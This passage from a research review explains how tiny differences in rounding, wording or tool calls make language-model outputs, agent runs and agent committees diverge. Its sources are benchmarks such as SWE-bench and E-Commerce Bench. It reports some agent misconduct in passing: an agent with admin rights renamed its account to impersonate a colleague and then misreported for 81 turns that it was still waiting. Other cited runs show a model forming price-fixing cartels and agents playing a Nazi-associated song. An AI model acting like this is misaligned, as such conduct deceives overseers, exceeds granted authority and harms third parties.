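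The two formats round very differently, so this is a fairly large disturbance. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) kept the format fixed and compared mathematically equivalent ways of running Qwen3-0.6B. The model processed a prompt alone or in a batch of four, with or without padding, and one token at a time or several guessed tokens at once. Rerunning the reference method reproduced all 60 texts exactly. The alternatives changed between 60% and 69% of 150 texts within 128 tokens. In one maths problem, the reference text continued "Two-thirds of the remainder are to" with "her", while two of the alternatives continued it with "family".

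*Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) made a similar comparison in FP16, which has more significant digits than BF16, and 94% of its 100-token texts were unchanged. In all three studies, the texts diverged where the margin was very small.

| Study | Difference between the runs | Margin where texts first split | Margin elsewhere (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues | BF16 or FP16 | Median about 0.00001 | 5.9 |
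| Khan and Kumar R | Way of running the model, in BF16 | Median 0.125, maximum 0.375 | 3.12 |
| *Text Speeding Itself Up* | One or several tokens at once, in FP16 | Median 0, maximum 0.023 | 3.0 |

Exact ties are common because the number formats are coarse. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so a logit between 16 and 32 must be a multiple of 0.125. Two tokens with slightly different exact scores can therefore round to the same stored score, and a one-step change in either score then determines which token is chosen. In Khan and Kumar R's data, 39% of first splits happened at exact ties, although only 1.5% of all positions were ties.

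These comparisons are observational, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) provides a causal test. Training models to keep wider margins reduced the number of tokens that changed with the batch by 35% and the number of diverging texts by 29%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The largest rounding errors stayed the same size.

How often should a token flip? *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives a formula for small, independent, normally distributed noise on the logits:

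P(flip) ≈ ρ(0) · σ / √π

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ρ(0) is the density of margins near zero, which measures how common near-ties are. If 1% of positions have a margin below 0.02, the density is about 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. With noise of σ = 0.01, the chance of a flip is then 0.0028 per token, or about one in 350, and halving the noise would halve that chance. If flips are independent, a 1,000-token text has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

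Khan and Kumar R's results roughly fit a constant risk of divergence at each token. When the model checked several guessed tokens at once, 32% of texts had changed by token 64 and 60% by token 128, and divergence did not cluster at any position. Du and colleagues found that reasoning models produced identical texts 10 to 15 percentage points less often than ordinary models of the same size, and had 1.7 times as many near ties. Reasoning models also write longer texts, which gives them more chances to diverge.

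### Identical text, then a jump

Jaca and colleagues studied the same process over whole texts. They ran their 1.5-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding on pairs of prompts whose vectors were a total distance of about 0.0004 apart. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with identical text. The distance between their internal vectors sometimes shrank during this phase, which makes the finite-time exponent negative. Then one run chose a different token, and the distance rose sharply before levelling off. The other pairs showed varied patterns.

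This doesn't look like the smooth exponential growth in the textbook formula, and exponential curves fitted the distances poorly. Jaca and colleagues therefore also report the number of tokens until the first different one, as a rough substitute for the time scale a Lyapunov exponent would give. That number probably depends more on how soon the text reaches a margin small enough for the perturbation to cross than on a steady growth rate.

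During the identical phase, the new tokens are the same in both runs. But the prompt's vectors still differ slightly, and attention uses them again at every step. Jaca and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting attention to the most recent tokens and varying how many were included.

- With a window of one token, each position sees only itself, and the runs never diverged.
- With very small windows, the runs diverged almost immediately.
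- With medium windows, they never diverged.
- With large windows, they diverged again, but later.

Jaca and colleagues argue that a medium window contains enough shared context to keep the first few tokens the same. These tokens then fill the window and push out the perturbed prompt. A large window still contains the prompt, so the perturbation can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

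Attention is the only part of the model that lets one position affect another, so a perturbation in the prompt must pass through it to reach a later token. The feed-forward blocks and normalisation treat each position separately, so they can't explain on their own why the window size matters. The feed-forward blocks do stretch differences, though, so attention isn't the only source of growth. The experiment is also confounded, because a model limited to a few tokens can no longer see the question and probably writes quite different text, with different margins. The shape of the pattern also depends on the size of the perturbation.

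*Beyond the Opening* (2026) found a similar long-range effect when a whole token was changed. In three DeepSeek reasoning models, the first token of the reasoning affected how long the reasoning became, even when the text in between was held fixed. The effect was concentrated at a small fraction of later positions, and blocking attention at those positions weakened it. An early difference can therefore influence a much later choice without changing the words in between.

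### Pushing a model across the margin

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, disturbed a model at places and strengths they chose. A committee of five agents, all running the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding, discussed three designs for a national health-care system over 20 rounds. They counted a displacement only if an unchanged rerun of the same call reproduced every token, as all 1,280 such reruns in the main experiment did.

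They then selected five calls to the model and, from the first ten tokens of each, chose two low-margin tokens and one high-margin token. In each trial, they added a displacement to the output of layer 27, near the end of the model, at one of these positions and let the model continue normally. The displacements pointed in many directions, and their lengths ranged from 0.1% to 100% of the output vector's length. They counted a trial as a branch if the text differed from the original within the next ten tokens.

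Low-margin positions branched in 604 of 5,120 trials, or 11.8%, and high-margin positions in none of 2,560. (The totals appear to include the reruns without a displacement, so the rate for actual displacements would be about 13.5%.) If one leaves out the two largest sizes, 142 of 3,840 low-margin trials still branched and no high-margin trials did. The trials aren't independent, because they all come from the same five calls, but the contrast was similar in further checks:

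| Check | Low-margin branches | High-margin branches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only tokens with letters or digits | 136 of 1,260 | 0 of 1,260 |
| Five other policy questions | 542 of 3,640 | 3 of 1,820 |
| A smaller model with 3 billion parameters | 53 of 308 | 0 of 154 |

The direction of the displacement also mattered. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai computed the direction that reduces the margin fastest and compared it with its exact opposite, using the same positions and displacement size. The margin-reducing direction led to a branch in 43.3% of trials and the margin-increasing direction in 2.5%. As Shimao and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge, calculus predicts which direction should produce more branches. The test shows that this prediction still holds after the remaining computation and several more tokens.

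They also took 15 of the low-margin branches and let the committee finish its discussion. The later text changed in all 15. In four, the agents' recorded preferences or decision also changed, and three of those four ended in a different final decision. When they displaced nothing, all 16 continuations matched the original to the end. The 15 branches were a selected set, so 3 out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often a changed word changes a decision.

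Shimao and Khern-am-nuai describe the injected displacements as stress tests. The experimenters chose the directions, and the largest displacement was as long as the vector itself, far beyond any rounding error. The 11.8% therefore does not measure how often a deployed agent would branch. The comparisons of number formats and batches above are the evidence that real rounding errors also take effect when margins are small.

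### Which changed words matter

A small margin shows where a word can easily change, but not whether the change matters, since two near-tied tokens may be synonyms. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, proposed that only a few tokens, which they called "forking tokens", have a large effect on the outcome. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question once. At each position in the answer, they then substituted every alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations for each, and recorded the final answers. This took about a million tokens per question, so they studied only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

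In one question about an actress, Robin Tunney was the most common final answer, and the correct one, until token 34. There the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and from then on nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Another fork was a punctuation mark. After the words "weekly consumption" in a maths problem, the most common answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by". (The correct answer was 21.)

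The share of questions with at least one abrupt shift in the likely answer was 63% for joining the last letters of four names, 43% for a broad set of exam questions, 27% for school maths and zero for a simple coin-flip puzzle. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

Later research often looked for forks by measuring entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that only a minority of tokens in reasoning text have high entropy, and that these are often connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "thus". It called the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", but high entropy alone doesn't show that a choice affects the result. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a role in planning the solution,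 while many of the others only varied the phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives a clearer example of a fork, in which a model comparing two financial figures had to decide whether one of them referred to 2023 or 2024.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, measured how much a single token affects whether a model answers correctly. They chose 500 maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one solution to each problem, they picked one of the positions where the model was most uncertain about the next token, then sampled 128 continuations from each plausible token. On average, the best token led to a correct answer 7.3 percentage points more often than the worst, and in a tenth of cases the gap was more than about 14 points.

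Part of that gap, possibly most of it, is sampling error. With 128 continuations each, five tokens that all had a true success rate of 50% would show an average gap of about 10 points between the best and the worst by chance alone. At a true success rate of 90%, the gap would be about 6 points. Some of the differences must be real, because Yang and colleagues could predict better than chance from the model's internal vectors which tokens would do well, and choosing tokens by these predictions improved the results. Still, the typical effect of one token is probably smaller than 7 points, even at uncertain positions in problems of medium difficulty.

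The timing of a change also matters. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) repeatedly interrupted models during their reasoning and made them answer immediately. About half of the reasoning tokens came after this answer had stopped changing, so a different word in that half is less likely to change the result.

Natural rounding differences changed answers rarely in some tests and often in others. Khan and Kumar R compared 192 pairs of differing answers to multiple-choice science questions, and the chosen option changed in only 2. Du and colleagues tested the model Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems and found that only 26% of texts were identical in the two number formats, but 98% of the programs had the same test outcome. On school maths, the same model got 19 of 100 problems right in one format and wrong in the other. Its overall accuracy barely differed, at 27% and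 28%, because the changes nearly cancelled out. For a similarly sized Llama model that got 66% of the problems right, only 2% changed. Answers may therefore change more often when a model is unsure of the solution, but two models are too few to establish that.

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Khan and Kumar R found no clear difference between models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues still saw divergence at 12 billion. Near ties also occur in much larger models, including the 235-billion-parameter model from the Feynman test.

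*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced larger models to begin their answers with tokens other than the most probable one, down to the twentieth most probable. Across nine combinations of models and datasets, accuracy changed by at most 6.3 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-72B it changed by 2.2 points, even though the twentieth token was about ten million times less probable than the first. Gemma4-31B's most probable opening token had a probability of 99.5%, so a rounding error would hardly ever change it. The accuracy figures are averages, so results on individual problems could have changed in both directions. The opening word may also matter less than a choice in the middle of the reasoning.

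For the strongest closed models, outside researchers can't compute a Jacobian or displace an internal vector. They can only observe where the texts split.

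## How tool calls and growing context spread a difference over many steps

When a chatbot writes a different word, only the rest of its answer can change. An agent also writes commands, so a different word can change what it runs. If two runs of an agent issue different commands, they can get back different output, and the model then works from different information in each run.

### From a changed word to a changed file

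In the two attempts at Django's Paginator class that Bjarnason and colleagues compared, the first token that differed came in the model's reasoning, before it had used any tool.

| Stage | Failed run | Successful run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Plans to search for the Paginator class | Plans to check the Django source code and considers two search commands |
| Tool call | Searches the file `django/core/paginator.py` | Searches the directory `django/core/` |
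| Tool response | Matches from that file | Matches from the whole directory |
| Edit | Puts the new method in the wrong place and breaks the syntax | Puts the new method in the right place |

This agent never shortened its context, so every tool response stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run. Each later step therefore started from different text in the two runs. After the edits, the files on disk differed as well. Python can't load a file with broken syntax, so if the failed run had gone on to test the Paginator class, it would have got an error instead of a test result.

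The difference could have disappeared at any stage. Both runs involved finding the same class, so the two phrasings could easily have led to the same search. Different searches can return the same lines, and a model can make the same edit after reading different lines. The model had guessed the right file in the failed run, so the narrow search didn't make failure inevitable.

The size of a change in a command is a poor predictor of the size of its effect. A search for `page_range` might return twenty lines and a search for `page_ranges` none, while two very different commands can return identical text.

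*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a run in which one stray token changed what the agent did next. The open model gpt-oss-120b was working on a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and tried to read a function. A control marker ended up inside the tool's name, so the agent program rejected the call. The marker wasn't visible to the model, which concluded that it had used the tool incorrectly. After a second attempt failed, it switched to a search and didn't read the function at that point.

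Some error messages allow runs to diverge more than others. After a dropped connection, the obvious response is to retry, and after a denied permission, it is to stop and tell the user. But *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that a missing file has no single correct response. The agent may need to try another path, use another command, or report the problem.

A changed action can separate two runs within a single step. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen first action from the list of options and ran the agent again. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and the pages they had reached shared 52% of their words. Over the next two steps, agreement on the action stayed between 22% and 27%, while the overlap between pages rose to 67%. The runs separated quickly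 and then stopped separating, at least by this measure. However, a forced change of action is a far larger disturbance than a rounding error.

Some actions also have effects that correcting the context cannot undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository and then to start a server from it. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. Deleting those steps from its context would not have changed the account's name back. Similarly, an agent restored to an earlier state may make the same payment twice.

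### Ten runs of every task

The Django pair comes from a much larger experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, with automated tests that decide whether a fix works. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a version of it with extra training for coding agents (DeepSWE-preview), and the 123-billion-parameter coding model Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds (the programs that run the agent loop and supply the tools): the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features. Each combination of model and scaffold ran ten times per task at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature the model's developers suggest. This makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 10 × 500 = 60,000 trajectories, averaging about 31 tool calls each.

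The runs usually split within the first 1% of their tokens. With nano-agent at the suggested temperature, the median first difference came at token 5 for DeepSWE-preview and token 9 for Qwen3-32B. At temperature 0, the medians were tokens 56 and 32, respectively.

Independent random draws would produce such early splits anyway, so the splits at temperature 0 are more informative. Rounding is the likely cause of the temperature 0 splits, because most runs had probably not called a tool before they split.

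Each run through the 500 tasks gives one score, the share of tasks solved. Across the 12 settings, the gap between the best and worst of ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Temperature 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation for any combination of model and scaffold. Once two runs' tokens differ, it seems to matter little whether a random draw or a rounding error caused the difference.

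These ranges understate how much individual results vary, because a task that one run loses can be offset by another that it gains. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore report two further measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task that the agent solved in c of m runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

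pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Both are then averaged over all tasks. For example, suppose an agent solves a task in 7 of 10 runs. Any five of those runs include at least one success, so pass@5 is 100%. Only 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain nothing but successes, so pass^5 is 8.3%. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1.

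The table compares two of the measured agents with two imaginary ones that have the same pass@1 as DeepSWE-preview.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Imaginary agent whose result on a task never varies | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Imaginary agent with the same chance on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |

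DeepSWE-preview lies between the two extremes. It solved 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five, so its results were mixed on 37.4% of tasks. On the rest, all five attempts had the same result, usually failure. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the task, but on more than a third of tasks it also depends on the run.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify these differences. Their token analysis doesn't test this, because it records where two runs first differ and not how far apart they are later.

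### Rewording the task

Researchers can change a prompt and follow the resulting difference from one step to the next. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) found that an extra space at the end of a prompt could change a model's answer in classification tasks, but those tasks needed only a single answer. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) studied reasoning over several steps.

Zhang and Guo rewrote 1,530 questions into about 11,150 variants that were supposed to have the same answers as the originals. Some variants changed the wording, through paraphrase or synonyms. Others changed only the presentation, by reordering sentences, reformatting the text or adding an irrelevant sentence. Zhang and Guo tested 68 settings. Sixty of these combined ten models with three sets of questions (school maths, competition maths, and questions that require facts from several documents) and two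 ways of working, either reasoning step by step or alternating between reasoning and actions. The other eight settings compared different models for writing the variants.

They then counted how often the agent's final answer differed from its answer to the original question. Among variants with similar amounts of changed text, the answers differed 19.7 percentage points more often after a change of wording than after a change of presentation. They differed more often after a change of wording in 64 of the 68 settings.

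The size of this gap depends heavily on one family of models. It was 11.1 points in the 48 settings without Qwen models, so it must have averaged about 40 in the 20 settings with them. A small Qwen model also wrote the new wordings, and another Qwen model judged whether each reworded question still had the same answer as the original. When a model from a different family repeated a sample of the judgements, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 settings. Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning of the original question.

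Zhang and Guo used 1,800 runs of another model, Qwen2.5-14B, for the step-by-step analysis. The first action usually stayed the same after a change of wording. From the second step on, however, the model's reasoning resembled the original run less after a change of wording than after a change of presentation. On a scale from 0 to 100, this gap in similarity grew from 5.6 points at step 2 to 9.3 at step 3, then levelled off at 8.8 at step 4. Zhang and Guo call this "stealth divergence" because someone who watched only the first action would miss it.

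They also measured cascade depth, the number of consecutive steps after the first difference that match nothing later in the original run. Changes of wording led to cascades 0.17 steps deeper, a small difference that the large sample makes statistically clear. In the main experiment, the extra depth was 0.38 steps for school maths, with no clear difference for the other two sets of questions.

Zhang and Guo argue that the gap between wording and presentation appears mainly when a capable model works on problems within its reach. In 28 of the original settings, the gap was 13.0 points under those conditions and −1.6 points for weak models or very hard problems. When they tested the same division on Qwen2.5-14B, the gaps were 1.1 and 0.4 points. The combined result is statistically significant, but nearly all of the difference comes from the original settings, so the new model provides little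 support for a link with capability.

### Changing a tool call during a run

A more direct test is to alter a tool call and see how the agent responds to the result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one. For example, if the agent asked for the weather in London, the tool received a request for Manchester. The agent saw the result and continued. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same model on the same task, in 1,085 pairs across seven models at temperature 0.

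The share of wrong results rose 22 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. It rose 44.7 points in the pairs where every call in the altered run was valid, but this isn't a clean estimate of the effect because which pairs qualify depends on what happened after the change. One model in the average rarely executed any tools, so a changed argument had little to affect.

These figures measure how often an error survives. Gurram's scoring requires a run to execute the correct call, so a run that never corrects the switch to Manchester counts as wrong even if nothing else goes wrong. The models were old by the standards of late 2026, and the tasks were short. Judging runs by their final text can miss such errors. A panel of language models compared the same answers with short task descriptions and found an increase of only 2.5 points, because a report on Manchester's weather looks as plausible as one on London's.

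An error's effect depends partly on what the agent reads afterwards. Later tool calls may reveal the correct information before the agent acts on the error, only after it has acted, or never. *SSCBench* (2026) argues that experiments should record which of these happened. Otherwise, researchers can't tell an agent that ignored a clear contradiction from one that never had a chance to notice the error.

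A changed tool call can affect both parts of an agent's state, its context and the environment. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) separates them by leaving the environment unchanged and altering only what the agent sees, for example by showing it an outdated or blank result, so any effect must start in the context. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the environment to an earlier step, executes a different action and lets the agent continue. For comparison, it also restores the same step, repeats the *original* action and lets the agent continue with new random draws.

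In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about the work of the company Andon Labs, Petersson (2026) describes an agent based on Google's Gemini that was running a radio station when a listener requested "Erika", a song best known as a marching song of the German army under the Nazis. The agent played it. Andon Labs then gave several models the same situation 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Whether repeated runs diverge at a given step can therefore depend on the model.

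### Runs of thousands of steps

Some of the longest runs come from simulated businesses. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models operate a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task was simple, but every model had some runs that derailed, for instance after misreading a delivery schedule. The current version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year and takes about 2,000 turns by Petersson's estimate. Its headline score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so it doesn't show the spread between them. Language models play the suppliers, so the market also varies from run to run.

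*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that variation. Its agents run online shops for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. Fixed rules determine what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept, so the same actions always have the same financial results. Eighteen models each ran the year five times, and the longest run took 3,599 turns. The table shows selected results, with money in thousands of yuan.

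| Model | Average turns | Average final assets | Standard deviation | Bankrupt runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,367 | 1,431 | 314 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 945 | 805 | 188 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,306 | 702 | 689 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 962 | 416 | 111 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 782 | 165 | 134 | 0 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,017 | 70 | 14 | 0 of 5 |

For the median model among the fourteen that never went bankrupt, the best of the five runs ended with 2.76 times as much money as the worst. The ratio was 1.55 for Kimi K2.6 and 57 for Qwen3.7-Max, whose runs ended with between ¥6,290 and ¥358,790.

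Fan and colleagues attribute such differences entirely to the agents' decisions rather than to chance. The market itself added no randomness, but the models used their normal sampling settings, so chance affected their decisions. A language model also worded the suppliers' messages slightly differently each time. The spread therefore shows how far apart runs of the same model can end up from the same starting position in a market with fixed rules, but it can't show how sensitive the agents are to a small change in their input.

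Final assets can also exaggerate how differently two runs behaved. If a business reinvests its profits, small differences in growth compound. At constant growth rates, a difference of 0.28 percentage points per day leaves one run with 2.76 times the other's assets after a year. The gap between two runs' assets can therefore grow exponentially without chaos, as it does under the rule x → 1.1x in the introduction.

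GPT-5.5's runs diverged through a different mechanism, a bankruptcy threshold. A run ends in bankruptcy after ten mornings in a row with a negative bank balance, and no run received any sales revenue before day 15. An agent that spends too much in the first week can therefore go bankrupt before its first sale pays out. This happened in two of GPT-5.5's five runs, both on day 17. The other three must have averaged about ¥1.18 million at the end. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) found that only 16% of runs survived all 132 months of a simulated company, although chance events there also contributed to the failures.

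Early choices can persist even when no rule enforces them. Agents in E-Commerce Bench could send each parcel by fast, standard or slow delivery. In 72 of the 88 runs that sold anything, at least 98% of the run's parcels went at a single speed. Yet for half of the models, the share of fast deliveries differed by more than 30 percentage points between runs. Fan and colleagues conclude that the choice of speed was closer to a random draw than a policy. The models probably repeated their earlier choices because their previous shipping commands were still in the context.

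Whenever the context reached 120,000 tokens, the agent program deleted about 60,000 tokens of the oldest exchanges, which happened about 17 times in an average run. A decision from January could still matter in December through the stock in the warehouse, the shops' reputations and the money in the bank. It could also survive in notes, since each agent could keep up to 20. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a start-up company, use of such notes was the strongest predictor of success.

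Runs can also differ in the kind of behavior they produce. In some of Andon Labs' business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs (*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*). Averages are usually steadier than single runs. When Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) repeated a set of 500-day simulations in *CEO Arena*, the overall ranking of models stayed the same, although some models swapped places in individual runs.

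### Divergence is not the same as accumulating error

A familiar argument holds that long tasks are hopeless for language models because errors accumulate. Suppose that an agent has a probability ε of making a fatal error at each step, independently of all other steps. Its chance of completing n steps is then

P(success) = (1 − ε)^n

With ε = 1%, the agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps 0.7% of the time.

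This argument is about the chance that one run stays correct, whereas chaos is about how far apart two runs get. An agent that made the same mistake at step 40 every time would always fail, but its runs wouldn't diverge. Two runs could also diverge without failing if they reached working fixes by different routes. Devstral-2 solved 49.1% of its tasks in all five attempts, although its runs also split early. A similar formula gave the chance that two texts are still identical after n tokens, but in that case the event at each step was the texts differing by a word, which is usually harmless.

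The argument also assumes that every error is final. If an agent can notice and correct mistakes, its chance of success can fall much more slowly than the formula predicts. How often agents correct their mistakes is a separate question from how quickly their runs diverge.

Failed runs often contain one early error that nobody corrects. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The study included only failures and looked for the earliest fault in each, so these figures don't show that early steps are especially dangerous. A language model also did the annotation. In 37 of the 88 runs that already had human labels, it placed the origin of the failure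 before the step that people had marked as decisive.

Long runs fail more often, but this alone doesn't support the accumulation argument, because failure can also make runs longer. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, found that failed runs were systematically longer because the agents retried, stalled and went back and forth. They also recorded the model's internal vectors at each turn of a run and measured how widely these were spread. Within a single run, failure looked more like getting stuck than spreading out. The spread grew more in successful runs than in failed ones for all six combinations of task and model, and the difference was statistically clear in four.

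## Divergence in groups of agents that talk to each other

When several agents work together, each agent reads the others' messages, so a changed word in one message can alter the contexts of the whole group. A group can also repeat one member's mistake, although people often expect it to be steadier than a single agent because individual mistakes can cancel out.

### How talking can shrink or widen a difference

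Mistakes cancel out most reliably when the agents don't talk to each other. If five agents each have an independent 70% chance of picking the right answer, the majority is right 84% of the time. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven sets of questions. A single copy averaged 72% accuracy, a majority vote averaged 77%, and groups that debated first averaged between 66% and 74%, depending on the debate format.

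Agents that do talk can still keep differences small if they average their opinions. In the DeGroot model, a standard model of how opinions spread, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the group's current ones:

x_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij · x_j(k)

Here x_i(k) is agent i's opinion in round k, and the weights w_ij are never negative and add up to 1 for each agent. Suppose two groups use the same weights and each agent's starting opinion differs by at most δ between the groups. The differences follow the same formula, so each new difference is a weighted average of the previous ones and never exceeds δ. The Lyapunov exponent therefore can't be positive. For example, if one of five agents starts at 0.65 instead of 0.60 and everyone then adopts the group's average, the groups end up only 0.01 apart.

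Language model agents don't always average each other's opinions. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three agents discuss medical diagnoses for five rounds. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability that the agents assigned to the correct disease often rose above every agent's first estimate, which averaging can't produce. They explain this by adding an "anchor" to the averaging model, a fixed opinion towards which each agent drifts whatever the others say. The model with anchors predicted new runs much better than averaging alone for Llama, but worse for gpt-oss-20b.

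Even with anchors, a small difference in starting opinions would disappear. At the strength that Pokharel and Dantu estimated, it would shrink by about a third per round, as long as the agents' steps don't overshoot. But if a reworded question shifted the anchors, two groups would move towards different end points.

Groups can also drift apart by chance. Choi and colleagues model debate by having each agent count the answers it has seen and pick its next answer with probability proportional to its count. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares this to a Pólya urn, from which one draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws have a lasting influence, so two urns with the same starting contents usually settle on different mixtures. Debate in Choi and colleagues' model doesn't change the average probability of the correct answer, but individual groups still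 drift apart.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of such feedback in much larger groups, using an adaptation of Music Lab, a well-known study of how people choose songs. One after another, agents picked four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Each of 13 models supplied the agents for 17 separate "worlds". In one world, the agents learned nothing about earlier choices. In eight, they saw how many recommendations each song had, and in the other eight the list was also sorted by that number.

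Without the counts, two random halves of the population gave almost the same share of recommendations to each song. With the counts, the shares differed much more between worlds for every model. When the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices were a better predictor of a song's later popularity than its popularity in the independent world, again for every model. Worlds of reasoning models were about half as unpredictable as those of other models.

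The worlds all started with counts of zero and differed only in the agents' random personas and sampled text. The experiment therefore shows that interaction can magnify chance differences, but it doesn't measure the effect of a small, deliberate change to the input.

### Committees that repeat exactly

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, by Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, made such changes. Committees of five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. The 12 scenarios covered immigration, health care, income support, climate, online speech and AI governance, and most had three options. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and gave a number for how strongly it preferred each option. At the end, the agents voted privately and the majority decided. In some committees the agents had roles: a Chair, who had to work towards a reasoned consensus,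 and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security.

For the controlled version, the researchers ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single GPU with greedy decoding and deterministic settings. Rerunning a whole discussion from the same text produced identical output. They prepared 20 versions of each scenario text: the original, ten rewordings by a language model, and nine that changed only the formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints.

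To measure how far the committees separate, they average the five agents' preferences in each round. For R committees, D(t) is the mean distance between these averages over all pairs:

D(t) = 2 / (R(R − 1)) · Σ_(i<j) ‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖

where p_i(t) is committee i's average preference in round t. If one committee's average is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another's is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the distance between them is √0.02 ≈ 0.14. The exponent λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. If D(t) grows exponentially, λ is its growth rate per round.

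The committees diverged over the rounds, both with and without roles, and λ was positive in nearly all scenarios. Different versions of the text often led to different decisions, especially on health care, income support, carbon pricing and the ranking of social media posts. In the health scenario, even versions that differed only in formatting diverged, so changes in meaning can't explain all of the divergence.

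Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim also had the agents judge each version once without discussion. The agents' decisions often varied less between versions than they had after discussion, particularly in the scenarios where they had varied most. The researchers conclude that the differences already exist in single judgements and that discussion tends to magnify them.

This comparison removes both the contact between agents and the 20 rounds of writing. A single agent that reconsidered the question 20 times might drift just as far. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, who displaced the internal vectors of a similar committee, acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate these effects either. A fairer control would be five agents that write for 20 rounds without reading each other's arguments.

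### Committees on commercial servers

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim also ran committees through companies' servers at temperature 0. Here they kept the prompt the same and repeated each discussion about 20 times, so the variation came from the servers. The plain committee was five copies of GPT-4.1-mini without roles. These are the results for the health scenario:

| Committee | λ | Growth of D(t) from round 3 to 20 | Rounds to double |
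| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.0221 | 1.5 times | 31 |
| With roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times | 13 |
| Mixed models | 0.0947 | 5.0 times | 7 |
| Mixed models with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times | 13 |

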